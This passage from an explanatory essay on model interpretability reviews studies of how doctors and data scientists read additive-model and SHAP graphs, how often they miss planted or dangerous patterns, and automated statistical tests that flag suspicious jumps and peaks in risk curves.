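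The doctors understood the graphs fairly well. They answered 83 per cent of the yes-or-no questions about them correctly and typically felt certain that they had read them properly. They also had to decide whether to include each graph in the final model, a task close to flaw detection. They hardly agreed on these decisions. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when everyone agrees and about 0 when agreement is no better than chance, was 0.01.

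Hegselmann and colleagues analysed how much the doctors agreed with one another, not how often they rejected the four suspect graphs. But agreement was low, with an alpha of 0.01, and this limits how well the doctors can have done. If all 12 had rejected the suspect graphs and accepted the others, alpha would have been 1. With an alpha of 0.01, the rejection rate for the suspect graphs was at most about 30 percentage points higher than for the others, and may have been no higher.

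The researchers had expected low agreement because the question was very open to interpretation. Some doctors accepted doubtful graphs and intended to treat the model's output with caution, while others accepted only graphs that matched what they knew. The result is therefore weaker evidence that doctors overlook flaws, but it is good evidence that understanding a graph isn't enough to decide whether to trust it, and that a repair made by one or two physicians might look quite different if others had made it.

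The doctors also had an easier job than they would in a real review. The researchers had already reduced the model to a manageable size of 68 graphs. A version with all the available features would have had 714 graphs for single features and 254,540 for pairs.

### Flaws that readers miss

The case reports don't show how many dangerous patterns their readers missed. Nobody usually learns of a missed flaw, and we know about the chest pain pattern only because someone later trained another model on the same patients. Researchers are also more likely to publish a striking discovery than a reading that found nothing. The successes are not independent either, since Caruana is an author of the 2015, 2022 and 2025 papers and all three use the pneumonia data.

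Counts of missed flaws come only from studies outside medicine. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) planted problems in census data and watched 11 data scientists explore a model trained on that data. Six had the graphs of an additive model, and the other five had plots from SHAP, a tool that divides the credit for a prediction among the features.

In one case, the researchers had replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data, which made predicted income spike at 38. Only four of the 11 participants found the problem, although one question was directly about age and income. Only one noticed that the same kind of employer appeared under three names, but ten realised that a model trained on 1994 data might not suit the present. Participants also leaned towards deploying the model even when they had noticed something suspicious.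 The two tools explained different models, so the study cannot isolate the effect of form, but it shows how much a motivated reader can miss in displays of this kind.

Experience may help less than one would hope. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, gave SHAP plots to 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists and asked them ten questions about the model and data. The experts got 74 per cent right and the novices 81 per cent. That difference could easily be chance, and the questions tested comprehension, not whether people could find flaws. But the researchers also saw that the experts skimmed the plots while the novices went through them thoroughly.

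Medical research has produced few such tests. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (2026), a review of models for sepsis in intensive care, found 64 studies that reported an explanation method, but few connected the explanations to what clinicians did or to the models' use with new patients.

Software can search for some suspicious patterns without getting tired. Lengerich and colleagues wrote two tests for the curves of an additive model. One looks for sudden jumps by replacing each possible jump with a straight line and comparing how well the two versions fit:

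T = log P(outcomes | original curve) − log P(outcomes | curve with the jump smoothed out)

A large T suggests the jump is real. The other test checks for places where risk rises to a peak and then falls, as it did with creatinine. It ignores dips because a healthy range in the middle of a scale normally produces a dip. Neither test would have caught the asthma pattern, because asthma is a yes-or-no feature, and a graph with only two values can't contain a peak or a sudden jump.
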